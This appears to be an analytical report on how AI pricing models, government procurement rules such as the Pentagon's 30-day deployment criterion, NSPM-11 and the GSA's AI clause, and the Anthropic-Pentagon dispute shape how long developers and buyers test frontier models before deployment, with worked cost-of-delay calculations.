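Enterprises can pay much less for reserved capacity if they commit for longer. Buyers often have to call the sales team for frontier model prices, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list includes an older model, Cohere's Command, at $49.50 an hour for reserved capacity with no commitment. The rate drops to $39.60 with a one-month commitment and $23.77 with a six-month commitment, which is 52% below the no-commitment rate.

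The clouds also differ in how easily customers can use reserved capacity for a new model. Azure is the most flexible: Microsoft offered GPT-5.6 on reserved capacity "from day one", so a customer with spare units could have used it immediately. However, each unit may process less text on a newer model. One unit handles 4,750 input tokens a minute on GPT-5 but only 2,400 on GPT-5.4, so a customer who switches needs about twice as many units to process the same input at the same speed.

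Amazon Bedrock's Reserved tier started in November 2025 with one Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025). AWS added two more in January 2026, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Opus 4.5* (2026). A Bedrock customer who wants guaranteed capacity for a new model may therefore have to wait for AWS to add it to the tier.

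Google lets customers reserve capacity for its own models while they are still in preview, so it can collect committed revenue from a model before general release. A customer can later move the order to the finished model but can't move it back. A preview model may already have been through most or all of its safety evaluation, so this option alone doesn't show that Google sells untested models.

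### Committing to spend

Large buyers can commit to spending money without reserving specific capacity. Customers who commit to spending millions of dollars a year with Anthropic or OpenAI get around 15% off list prices, according to managers at three software firms that buy from both developers. *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (Parekh, 2026) reports this figure in its summary of an article in The Information. More than 100 firms each spent over $10 million with Anthropic in the year to June 2026, and more than 1,000 spent over $1 million.

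Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how they treat a customer that uses up its commitment early. Anthropic ends the discount as soon as the customer reaches the limit in its contract, and the customer must negotiate a new deal or pay more. One buyer said the calls and emails from Anthropic's sales staff start "the second you hit the cap". OpenAI gives customers the rest of the calendar month and one more month to negotiate before it returns them to list prices. Amazon, Microsoft and Google typically continue the discount until the agreement ends, according to NPI Financial, which helps large companies negotiate software deals.

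Losing a 15% discount raises the price by about 18%, because the customer pays a dollar for what used to cost 85 cents. Suppose a customer commits $12 million for a year at that discount and spends $1.5 million a month. The commitment runs out after eight months. The same use then costs about $1.76 million a month at list price, which adds roughly $1 million over the remaining four months.

A customer that has overestimated its needs faces the opposite incentive. If its contract is take-or-pay and it has used only $8 million of the $12 million by December, it can use another $4 million worth of tokens at no extra cost, which gives it a reason to start projects in a hurry. A commitment can speed up adoption or slow it down, depending on whether the buyer overestimated or underestimated its use. Most of the buyers who complained publicly in 2026 had underestimated.

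### Paying for results

Sierra and Fin, two companies that sell AI agents for customer support, charge for each resolved conversation. This affects the choice of model. Suppose such a company charges $1 per resolution and buys its model by the token, and each conversation takes 20,000 input and 2,000 output tokens. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens on OpenAI's rate card for businesses, so the model costs 6 cents per conversation, whether or not it is resolved. If half the conversations are resolved, the company takes in an average of 50 cents per conversation and keeps 44 cents after paying for the model. GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much, so the company would have to resolve 74% of conversations to keep the same amount.

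But if a new model resolves more conversations at the old price, each extra resolution is nearly all profit, and the company has good reason to switch immediately. The company may not be penalized for the model's mistakes, because a conversation may count as resolved when a customer accepts a confident wrong answer and leaves.

Riskified, which screens online orders for fraud, has a stronger reason to be careful with new models. It takes a percentage of each order it approves and guarantees the merchant against chargebacks, which are payments reversed after a dispute. If a new model approved fraudulent orders, Riskified would have to cover the losses. Outcome-based pricing encourages a seller to test a model before adopting it when the contract makes the seller pay for bad results rather than just lose the fee.

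Few other kinds of work suit this structure. Bain observes that companies dispute which advertisement led to a sale and have no consistent way to measure a programmer's productivity. Even when companies can agree on a result, vendors find the contracts slow to negotiate and hard to bill at scale.

### One bill, three structures

A company with 1,000 users, each consuming 2 million input tokens and 0.4 million output tokens a month, would have a monthly metered bill of $40,000 at GPT-6 Astra's list price, split equally between input and output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices for Fable 5.2 of $8 (input) and $40 (output) per million tokens, a fifth less than Anthropic charged for its predecessor. At those prices, the same usage would cost $32,000.

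The two hypothetical alternatives are a seat at $60 per user per month with no usage limit and a reservation at $150,000 a month that covers every level of use shown.

| Use, compared with the base case | Metered, GPT-6 Astra | Metered, Claude Fable 5.2 | $60 seats | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | $40,000 | $32,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| 1.5 times | $60,000 | $48,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |
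| 3.75 times | $150,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| 10 times | $400,000 | $320,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |

At Astra's prices, the seats cost the same as metering when use reaches 1.5 times the base, and the reservation does at 3.75 times. At Fable's lower prices, those multiples are about 1.9 and 4.7. If use rises tenfold, as it plausibly could when employees go from asking questions to running agents, the seller of the $60 seats provides $400,000 worth of tokens for $60,000 and would not want to keep offering them for long.

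Anthropic charges a fee per seat plus a charge for usage. At the reported seat fee of $20, 1,000 users of Fable 5.2 would cost $52,000 in the base case and $340,000 if they used it ten times as much. The seat fees' share of the bill would fall from more than a third to about 6%.

Buyers can lower a metered bill substantially. If three-quarters of the input qualifies for Astra's cached rate, the base bill falls from $40,000 to $26,500. With GPT-6 Sol, the base bill is $8,000 even without caching. Buyers can also choose a lower level of reasoning effort. OpenAI charges the same per token at every level, but a higher level can use more tokens.

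The company would have to reserve more capacity than its monthly total suggests, because office workers use a model mostly during the day. If all the base use falls within 22 eight-hour working days, the company needs about 38,000 output tokens a minute, nearly four times Bedrock's minimum. That capacity sits idle for about three-quarters of the month. The same output would fit within Bedrock's minimum if it were spread evenly over every hour.

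### How buyers reacted to rising bills

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget by April, and its chief technology officer said he was "back to the drawing board", according to TechRadar. Employees were probably using far more tokens than Uber had planned for. Anthropic's switch to metering can't explain much of the overspending, because it came only that month and existing contracts kept their old terms until renewal. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, has said that the cost of tokens is becoming harder to justify, Marketing Brew reports.

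Other large buyers looked for cheaper ways to do the same work. Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff expected to pay Anthropic around $300 million in 2026 and wished for a "smart router" that would send easy questions to cheaper models. Microsoft cancelled access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for staff in several product divisions. CodeRabbit, a code-review service that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, got most of its models from Anthropic in the spring but had switched mostly to OpenAI by October, according to Parekh.

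Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports that an AI consultant told the outlet a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. At the rates in the worked example, that would pay for a normal month's use by 12.5 million employees. This is the most dramatic story but also the weakest evidence, because the client is anonymous, the account is secondhand, and the sum is so large.

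The same article cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Even so, US enterprises surveyed by KPMG expected to spend an average of $207 million on AI over the next 12 months, nearly double the figure from a year earlier. Some smaller firms seem content with the expense. Full Glass Wine, which uses ChatGPT and Gemini for tasks like turning its sommeliers' notes into copy, has added AI to its budget because it lets staff work faster.

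### Does prepaid capacity hurry buyers?

Nobody seems to have measured whether buyers with prepaid capacity adopt new models sooner than buyers who pay by the token, but the contract terms give prepaid buyers some reason to. A company whose reserved capacity is idle for three-quarters of the month can run agents overnight at no extra cost, and on Azure those agents can use a newly released model. A manager who has to defend the purchase may prefer a hasty project to reporting that the capacity went unused.

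But idle capacity also makes testing free. The same company could run a new model through thousands of its own test cases at night while the old model continues to serve customers during the day. Waiting for the results wastes none of the reserved capacity, because the old model can use it just as well. A company that reserves capacity before it has any model in use faces more pressure to deploy. Microsoft's advice to set up the model first helps to prevent that mistake. Buyers also seem willing to leave prepaid products unused. Bain points out that under traditional seat licences, a significant share of what customers buy often goes to waste.

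Google's terms create a firmer deadline. A customer owes the full fee even if Google discontinues the model before the reservation ends, and Google recommends switching before the discontinuation date. A company with a one-year reservation may therefore have to adopt a successor before it has finished its own checks. Amazon's commitments last one or three months, so less money is at stake.

Metering makes small trials cheap. A company would pay $800 a month for twenty employees to use GPT-6 Astra at the base level, and it could stop at any time. Microsoft recommends paying by the token for development and testing. AWS suggests evaluating models on Flex, a slower tier that costs half the standard price for many models. Running 5,000 test cases, each with 50,000 input and 5,000 output tokens, would cost $3,750 at Astra's standard rates, probably less than the staff time needed to write them.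 Claude Enterprise is a little less convenient for a trial because Anthropic bills seats annually and customers who sign up online can't remove them mid-term. Twenty seats at $20 a month each cost $4,800 for the year, not including usage.

Metering can also make people less willing to experiment. CJ Combs, a sales director at the consultancy Columbus, told IT Brew that he began 2026 using the best models for everything because "the marginal cost of another prompt felt like zero". After running into usage limits, he stopped treating AI "like a sketchpad" and saved it for his most important work. He is only one user, but his account is consistent with the financial incentives. He had no financial reason to delay using the newest model under a flat fee, but metering might lead him to skip the casual experiments through which he would have found its faults.

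Whether metered pricing encourages a buyer to adopt a new model early depends largely on the new model's price. At OpenAI's listed rates, the company in the worked example would pay $16,000 a month for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. Moving to GPT-6 Astra would add $24,000 a month, so the company would save money for as long as it kept testing before switching. Moving to GPT-6 Sol would halve its bill, so each month of testing before the switch would cost it $8,000 in lost savings, or $80,000 at ten times the use. A customer paying a flat price per seat would save nothing by switching early to the cheaper model, because the seller would keep the difference.

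## What contracts and procurement rules say about speed and testing

Contract terms unrelated to price can also hurry a buyer. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon's CDAO to arrange deliveries so that developers' latest AI models are in use "within 30 days of public release". His strategy memo, issued under the Pentagon's new name, the Department of War (2026), makes this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition".

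### Thirty days from public release

The deadline is counted from the day the developer releases the model, so it directly shortens the buyer's testing. If a developer releases a model on 1 March, the Pentagon has until 31 March to approve it for military networks, test it on military work and put it into use. If the developer spends another month on its own safety evaluation and releases the model on 1 April, the Pentagon's deadline moves to 1 May, and the criterion does not penalize the developer for waiting.

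The criterion may still affect developers indirectly. A company that wants military orders must be able to deliver a secure version within weeks of release, so it will probably start preparing that version while it is still testing the model. Once its engineers and the Pentagon's have agreed on a schedule, postponing the release becomes more awkward. The memo doesn't define "public release", so the delivery period might not begin when a model goes first to a selected group, as GPT-6 Astra did. If the Pentagon belonged to that group, it could use the extra weeks for testing.

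Other parts of the memo put more pressure on testing. Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers" in areas including "test and evaluation and certification". The wording is ambiguous, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing rules among the obstacles. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The CDAO must also measure the main projects' deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and future funding depends mainly on the last two. A project leader who spends an extra month on testing looks slow in the monthly report and has no users to report.

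The memo made benchmarks for "model objectivity" a primary procurement criterion and gave the CDAO 90 days to set them. These benchmarks concern ideological bias rather than dangerous capabilities or misaligned behaviour.

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that the Pentagon can't work with models that are "months or years old". He also says that putting AI in operators' hands produces useful feedback within days, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He has a point about old models, because staff keep using the previous model while they wait for a new one, and the previous model may be less reliable. The argument is weaker when the new model can do dangerous things that the old one couldn't.

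Some delays have little to do with testing. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has described a pilot that uses AI agents for part of the paperwork behind an authority to operate (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). If an agent writes a compliance document in an hour instead of a week, the Pentagon saves time without skipping a test, whereas a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board might save the same time by skipping one.

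In practice, the Pentagon has taken much longer than 30 days to add new suppliers. ChatGPT and Grok reached its GenAI.mil portal on 31 August 2026, more than eight months after the portal opened (MeriTalk, *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*). OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*). Both products were military versions that needed security accreditation. Updating an existing supplier's model should be quicker.

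### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which extends the push for speed to the intelligence agencies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says it directs "the rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), officials had 120 days both to revise their procurement processes for rapid onboarding and to develop standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

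Both were therefore due on 3 October. No public version of either seems to have appeared by early December, so it's unclear whether a model must pass the new tests before an agency can accept or pay for it. Officials will publish the testing methods only "where appropriate", so some may never become public. If the tests took longer to write than the purchasing rules, agencies could buy models quickly before there was an agreed way to check them.

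NSPM-11 calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and for security and reliability tests. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to rights.

Another provision makes early testing more important. It requires agencies to use contract clauses that prevent any company from disabling, degrading or materially modifying an AI system the agencies rely on. Developers normally keep some ability to restrict or repair a model after release, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for selling access through an API. If a military contract takes that ability away, the developer can't easily fix a fault that testing missed.

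NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Pentagon had tried to exclude one developer before the memorandum was issued.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services. It also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Anthropic already had its prototype agreement with the CDAO, and the military was using Claude on classified networks through a system from the defence contractor Palantir. According to Anthropic, its Pentagon contracts had never included the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to allow either.

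On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026) writes that the military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the designation. They had negotiated it in a few days, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that it was "rushed". The agreement allows any lawful use but refers to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After a public backlash, Altman announced amendments on 2 March that rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that defence intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use its services.

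Anthropic sued in a federal court in California over the designation and Trump's order. It also planned a challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington, because the Pentagon had designated it under a second statute.

The GSA proposed similar terms for civilian agencies. The March draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies. FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback* noted that the draft resembled the policy behind Anthropic's dispute. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the GSA dropped both terms in June. By November the GSA's price list offered Claude to all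 federal agencies, but that doesn't mean the Pentagon has accepted Anthropic's limits.

The dispute shows how hard a large buyer can press a developer to loosen safeguards. The government put all of Anthropic's federal business at risk over two limits on use. This threat was stronger because other companies wanted the work. Altman expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." But the government also depended on Anthropic. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used its legal powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

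The two sides disagreed about permitted uses, not about a release date or an unfinished test. Pricing played no visible part in the dispute, and they would have had the same disagreement under a flat fee or a charge per token.

The outcome could still affect testing, because developers evaluate a model together with its safeguards. If a contract calls for a version that refuses fewer requests, the earlier results don't fully describe that version. Somebody should then test it, and under the January strategy the Pentagon has 30 days from public release to do so.

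### Why contracts are a weak substitute for law

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract". Unlike a statute, which applies to everyone and is debated publicly, a contract binds only its signatories, and often nobody else can read it. OpenAI published parts of its agreement without saying what kind of contract it was.

A developer's options in a dispute depend on the kind of contract it has. Much of the reporting suggests that the Pentagon's AI deals are other transactions, like the 2025 prototype agreements. If so, the standard law on federal contract disputes doesn't apply, and a developer has only the remedies it negotiated. Even under a standard contract, a supplier normally has to keep working during a dispute and seek money later. A developer that thought the Pentagon was misusing its model might not get a decision until months or years after the misuse. It could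 try to end the contract, but that would mean withdrawing the technology altogether, which the government might not allow.

Tillipman thinks technical controls may protect better than contract language. A filter can stop a forbidden use as it happens. OpenAI says it runs its models only in the cloud for this work, operates the filters and monitoring itself, and involves staff with security clearances. But Tillipman asks which term prevails if the filter blocks a lawful use, and she reads the January strategy as favouring the lawful use.

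Her argument applies to testing too. If only a contract requires a test, a buyer in a hurry can waive it, and a developer that wants to be paid has little reason to object. California's SB 53 is harder to avoid because it applies to large developers no matter who buys their models.

One advantage of contracts is that they can be changed quickly. OpenAI and the Pentagon changed their agreement within three days of announcing it, faster than any legislature would have moved. Public comment can also improve a contract, as it did the GSA's. Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" when the final version dropped most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The GSA also adopted a definition of protected government data that closely resembles one she had proposed.

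### Rules that call for testing

The GSA issued its final clause on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. It applies when the government buys a product that handles government data and has a language model as a material feature. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the GSA planned to include the clause in a November update to its Schedule contracts, the large catalogue agreements for commercial products. The clause overrides a seller's ordinary commercial terms, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains, so a developer can't use them to avoid the notice periods.

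Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describe the periods that affect testing:

| Event | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|
| It plans to add or replace a model | Give 30 calendar days' written notice |
| It is about to discontinue or replace a model in use | Make reasonable efforts to offer the successor alongside the old model for at least 30 calendar days for a major version, or 15 for a minor one |
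| It finds that a change has weakened safeguards or made answers worse | Notify the government within 7 calendar days |
| Another company controls the model and is retiring it | Pass on the notice within 5 business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when available |

The provision in the second row gives agencies time to compare two models before they lose the old one, but it doesn't stop them from adopting the new model on its first day. The provision in the last row may weaken this protection considerably, because agencies buy ChatGPT and Claude through resellers, which don't decide when OpenAI or Anthropic retires a model. A reseller may owe the agency only prompt notice and its best efforts.

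The government can also run its own automated tests on the product as its staff use it. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the tests may cover safety, truthfulness, bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what the last category means. An administration could use that category to reject models for political reasons.

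Neither acceptance nor payment depends on passing these tests. The government's main remedy is to suspend use of the model, which it can do at any time. The effect on the developer depends on how the agency pays. The metered agreements for ChatGPT and Claude have no minimum, so the developer's revenue from an agency stops when that agency stops using the model. Google has already received its $0.47 for Gemini, and a suspension would save it money on computing. If an order is terminated because of the supplier's own failure, the clause also caps what the supplier owes for decommissioning at 25% of the affected order, or about 12 cents on a $0.47 order.

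Agencies don't have to test a model on USAi, the GSA's evaluation suite, before they order it. The GSA's price list doesn't set a passing score for any model.

The Office of Management and Budget sets broader rules for civilian agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 covers how they buy AI, and a companion, M-25-21, covers how they use it. Agencies must test AI before deployment if it is "high-impact", meaning that it serves as a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Purchase contracts must support this testing. Payment does not depend on the test, however, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive it. A chatbot that helps staff draft letters would probably not count as high-impact. Neither memorandum covers national security systems.

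European public bodies can use model contract clauses for AI, which an expert group supported by the European Commission updated in 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to test the system before delivery and, if the buyer asks, to test it in the buyer's environment. The clauses are voluntary and leave acceptance, payment and delivery dates to the main contract. A buyer that wanted to withhold payment until the system passed its tests would have to add that term to the main contract.

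Governments also test some models before release, separately from any purchase. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements didn't give the institute a veto over release, and no sale to the government depended on the results.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee at each company. It creates no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), though Trump called it morally binding. The auditors are supposed to check whether a developer's controls work, but the accord doesn't make government purchases depend on what they find.

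### Terms that could protect testing time

Buyers could go further and pay only after a model passes an agreed evaluation. For access to frontier models, this is still a proposal, though Savan Kong's plan to tie large AI orders to measured results comes close. Such a term would remove the reward for skipping the test, but the developer would still want to pass quickly. If an agency pays $1 million a month once the model passes, and the contract ends on a fixed date, a two-week delay costs the developer about $500,000. If the contract instead runs for 12 months from whenever the model passes, the developer gets the same total two weeks later, so the testers face much less pressure. In both cases, somebody other than the developer should run the test, and the parties should choose the test before they know the results.

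The GSA's evaluation window already provides a limited right to stay on a tested version. Zava recommends that private buyers copy it at their next renewal, find out when the window starts, and keep their own test cases so that they can use the window. Developers already give some notice before retiring a model. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave customers 61 days. OpenAI planned to shut down its Evals dashboard and API, which customers use to test models, also on 30 November. A customer that relied on those tools might have had to rebuild its tests while comparing two models. A longer right to stay would cost developers money, since they would have to reserve chips for old models, and customers might keep using a version with known faults.

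A contract could also let a developer postpone delivery without penalty when a safety evaluation is unfinished. No published agreement for a frontier model seems to include such a clause. The Pentagon extended OpenAI's prototype agreement by a year, which shows that dates can change, but a developer can't plan around an extension it hasn't been promised. The clause would need to specify the evaluation and limit the number of extra days, or a supplier could blame safety for any late delivery.

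Finally, buyers could pay developers to give outside evaluators access before release. Agencies pay to use USAi, but that covers models already on the market. Google's customers can reserve capacity on preview models, but they don't have to test anything. A fee for evaluators' access would give developers some income during testing, though probably not enough to change a release date. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $10 billion in June 2025, or about $27 million a day. If a new model raised that by a tenth, each day of delay would cost OpenAI about $2.7 million in sales. A fee that large seems unlikely, but a much smaller one could pay for the staff and computing that evaluators need.

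## What economic theory and experiments predict

A developer that keeps testing a finished model gives up the profit it would have made by selling it, but lowers the chance of releasing something that does serious harm. Payment terms change how much profit it gives up, so simple arithmetic can show which terms make waiting expensive. Experiments are needed to test whether people respond to these incentives as predicted.

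### When it pays to keep testing

Software companies have long faced the same choice about when to release a product. If they release it early, they have bugs to fix and unhappy customers, and if they release it late, they lose sales. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a rule that Dalal and Mallows published in 1988 for finding the release date with the lowest expected loss.

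For a frontier model, suppose the developer loses a profit of *c* for each day it waits. One more day of testing lowers the chance of a serious failure by *r*, and such a failure would cost the developer *B* in damages, fines and lost customers. Another day of testing is worthwhile as long as

*r* × *B* > *c*

Testers usually find the obvious faults first, so *r* shrinks as testing goes on. The developer should stop testing when the profit it would lose by testing for one more day equals the resulting reduction in the expected harm it would bear itself.

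*B* excludes harm to anyone the developer doesn't have to compensate. If a model helped a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, patients would suffer most of the harm, and a developer that counted only its own losses would stop testing too soon. But customers go without a better model during testing, so the longest test isn't always best for society.

The figures in this example are invented, except the price, which is what OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra's output. Suppose a new model adds sales of 200 billion output tokens a day at $50 per million, or $10 million a day. At a 70% margin, the developer makes $7 million a day in profit, so a 14-day delay costs it $98 million. If testing during those 14 days cuts the chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1.5%, waiting pays only if a failure would cost the developer more than $19.6 billion ($98 million divided by 0.005), which is more than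 five years of the new model's sales. If customers instead pay a flat fee and the delay costs $20 million in lost renewals, the threshold is $4 billion.

The gap between these thresholds can amount to weeks of testing. Suppose every two weeks of testing costs the same but removes only half as much risk as the previous two.

| Fortnight of testing | Chance of serious failure afterwards | Loss that would justify it, metered | Loss that would justify it, flat fee |
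|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5% | $19.6 billion | $4 billion |
| Second | 1.25% | $39.2 billion | $8 billion |
| Third | 1.125% | $78.4 billion | $16 billion |
| Fourth | 1.0625% | $156.8 billion | $32 billion |

A developer that would lose $20 billion from a failure tests for two weeks if its customers pay by the token and for six weeks if they pay a flat fee. One that would lose only $3 billion skips the extra testing in both cases, and one that would lose $200 billion completes all eight weeks in both. Payment terms therefore matter most to developers whose potential losses fall between these extremes.

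The example assumes that the developer never recovers the profit lost during a delay. That is reasonable if something better will replace the model on a fixed date, regardless of when the developer releases it. But if the model would sell for exactly one year after its release, a delay only postpones the income. If capital costs 10% a year, a 14-day delay then costs $9.8 million instead of $98 million, and the threshold drops to just under $2 billion.

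The calculation also assumes that testing takes only 14 days, but testers may find a fault that takes longer to fix. If there is a one in five chance of a fault that adds 30 days, the expected delay rises to 20 days, the cost to $140 million and the threshold to $28 billion. Because finding a fault can prolong the delay, a developer in a hurry has some reason to test less thoroughly.

### How payment terms change the cost of waiting

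Under metered pricing, the developer loses the margin on the extra use for each day it delays deployment, starting with the first. The pressure to deploy therefore continues throughout the delay, without a sudden increase at any particular date.

Under a flat fee, customers have already paid, so delaying a release loses the developer money only if it deters new customers or leads existing ones to leave at renewal. A developer with $10 billion a year in annual contracts, spread evenly, has about $384 million up for renewal in any two-week period. If the delay led customers accounting for 7.5% of that sum to switch to a rival, the developer would lose about $29 million in yearly revenue, or $20 million in profit at a 70% margin. If all the contracts instead ended on the same day, the developer would have a strong reason to release something impressive shortly before.

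Under a flat fee, a delay can also save running costs. If the new model costs $1 million a day more to run for these customers, waiting 14 days saves $14 million. The net cost of delay falls to $6 million and the threshold to $1.2 billion. But the developer could save a similar amount by releasing the model with a tight usage limit, so an expensive model won't necessarily stay in testing longer.

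Reserved capacity brings in the same income whether customers use it for an old model or a new one. On Azure, where reservations carry over between models, a delay costs the developer little unless the new model would have led customers to buy more units, which it might have, since some newer models need more units for the same input. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS adds models to the reserved tier one at a time, so customers may wait to buy until the model they want is available, and a delay could then mean losing whole reservations. Google loses less by postponing a general release, because customers can already reserve capacity for its preview models.

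Under a committed-spend contract, the amount a developer loses by delaying a model depends on whether the customer has used up its minimum commitment. A customer running below its minimum owes the same amount with or without the new model, so any extra use only adds to the developer's costs. Above the minimum, the customer pays for each extra token, and the developer loses as much by waiting as it would under plain metering.

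A milestone payment gives a developer that is ahead of schedule no reason to hurry, because it loses nothing by waiting until the due date. A developer that is behind could lose the whole sum, so it is tempted to cut whatever comes last, which is often testing. Suppose that 14 more days of testing would lower the chance of a failure by half a percentage point but make the developer miss a $2 million payment, about what the Pentagon obligated for OpenAI's prototype. Waiting would be worthwhile if a failure would cost the developer more than $400 million. If missing the date also lowered its chance of winning the other $198 million under the ceiling by ten percentage points, and all the money were profit, the expected cost of waiting would be $21.8 million and the threshold about $4.4 billion.

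Outcome-based pricing makes delay costly only if the new model is better at the task that buyers pay for. A company that handles a million support conversations a day at $1 per resolution would earn an extra $100,000 a day with a model that resolved 60% of them rather than 50%. The company loses money only on failures that somebody counts. Riskified's guarantee against fraudulent orders instead raises *B* without changing *c*. Most companies that charge by outcome aren't frontier developers, though. If they buy their models by the token, the developer still has the same cost of delay as under metered pricing.

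A developer earns almost nothing from a nominal-price offer, so in the short run a delay saves it computing costs. The developer gains later, if users become locked in to its product. Suppose a delay leads 2% of a million government users to settle on a rival's product, and each would have brought in $100 a year in profit for three years. The developer loses $6 million, which gives a threshold of $1.2 billion. The potential loss is largest while staff are still forming habits.

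A developer usually sets one release date for many kinds of customer, so its cost of delay is the total across its contracts. If 60% of the business in the example were metered and 40% were on flat fees, a two-week delay would cost $66.8 million and the threshold would be about $13.4 billion. Anthropic should therefore have increased its cost of delay when it moved its business customers from flat fees towards per-token pricing, if nothing else changed.

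### Rivals, busy chips and older models

The metered threshold of $19.6 billion is sensitive to assumptions that have nothing to do with payment terms.

| Change to the metered example | Cost of 14 days' delay | Loss that would justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | $98 million | $19.6 billion |
| Half the use would otherwise have gone to the developer's older model, at the same profit per token | $49 million | $9.8 billion |
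| The chips are already full, and the new model displaces sales worth $5 million a day in profit | $28 million | $5.6 billion |
| Price competition cuts the margin from 70% to 10%, with use and running costs unchanged | $4.7 million | $0.9 billion |
| A rival releases first and keeps customers worth $1 million a day in profit for a year | $463 million | $92.6 billion |

When a developer delays a new model, customers often keep buying the old one, so the developer loses only the difference in revenue between the two. It may lose nothing if the new model is cheaper. GPT-6 Sol costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol for the same use, so customers who switched would have to use about twice as many tokens for OpenAI to earn the same revenue. A developer with no rivals might be happy to keep testing such a model for months.

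Scarce computing power has a similar effect. When every chip is busy, the developer can serve the new model only by serving less of something else, so its gain from release is the difference in profit per chip between the two. Tests also use chips, which adds to the cost of a long evaluation. Flat-fee customers become especially burdensome, because their extra tokens displace tokens that someone else would have paid for.

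Competition can raise or lower the cost of delay. It lowers the cost by forcing prices down, so that each day's sales earn less. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) gives an example of two providers whose costs are 1 cent and 4 cents a token and whose prices are 6 and 7 cents. If they compete for a customer who finds their answers equally good, the cheaper provider has to lower its price to 4 cents, and its profit per token falls from 5 cents to 3. In the paper's experiments with an auction between providers, the most cost-competitive provider had a margin of 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the quality the buyer demanded. The experiments used open models from the Llama and Qwen families, so the range doesn't show what frontier developers earn, but it suggests that the assumed 70% is on the high side for a contested market.

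Competition to be first has the opposite effect and makes payment terms much less important. If a rival deploys first and keeps $365 million in profit over the following year, a two-week delay costs the developer $463 million under metering and $385 million under a flat fee. The corresponding thresholds are $92.6 billion and $77 billion. The metered threshold was almost five times the flat-fee one without the rival, but is only about a fifth higher with it. A developer that fears losing its customers permanently therefore has nearly as much reason to hurry under a flat fee as under metering.

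### Paying for what can be measured

Payment terms may also affect how carefully a developer tests in the time it has. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explained why an employer might sensibly pay a fixed wage even when it has good, objective measures of output. Most jobs involve several tasks, and some are easier to measure than others. The more a factory worker is paid for each item, the more time the worker will take away from maintaining the machine to make more items. If maintenance matters enough and the employer can't measure it, the best rate per item may be zero.

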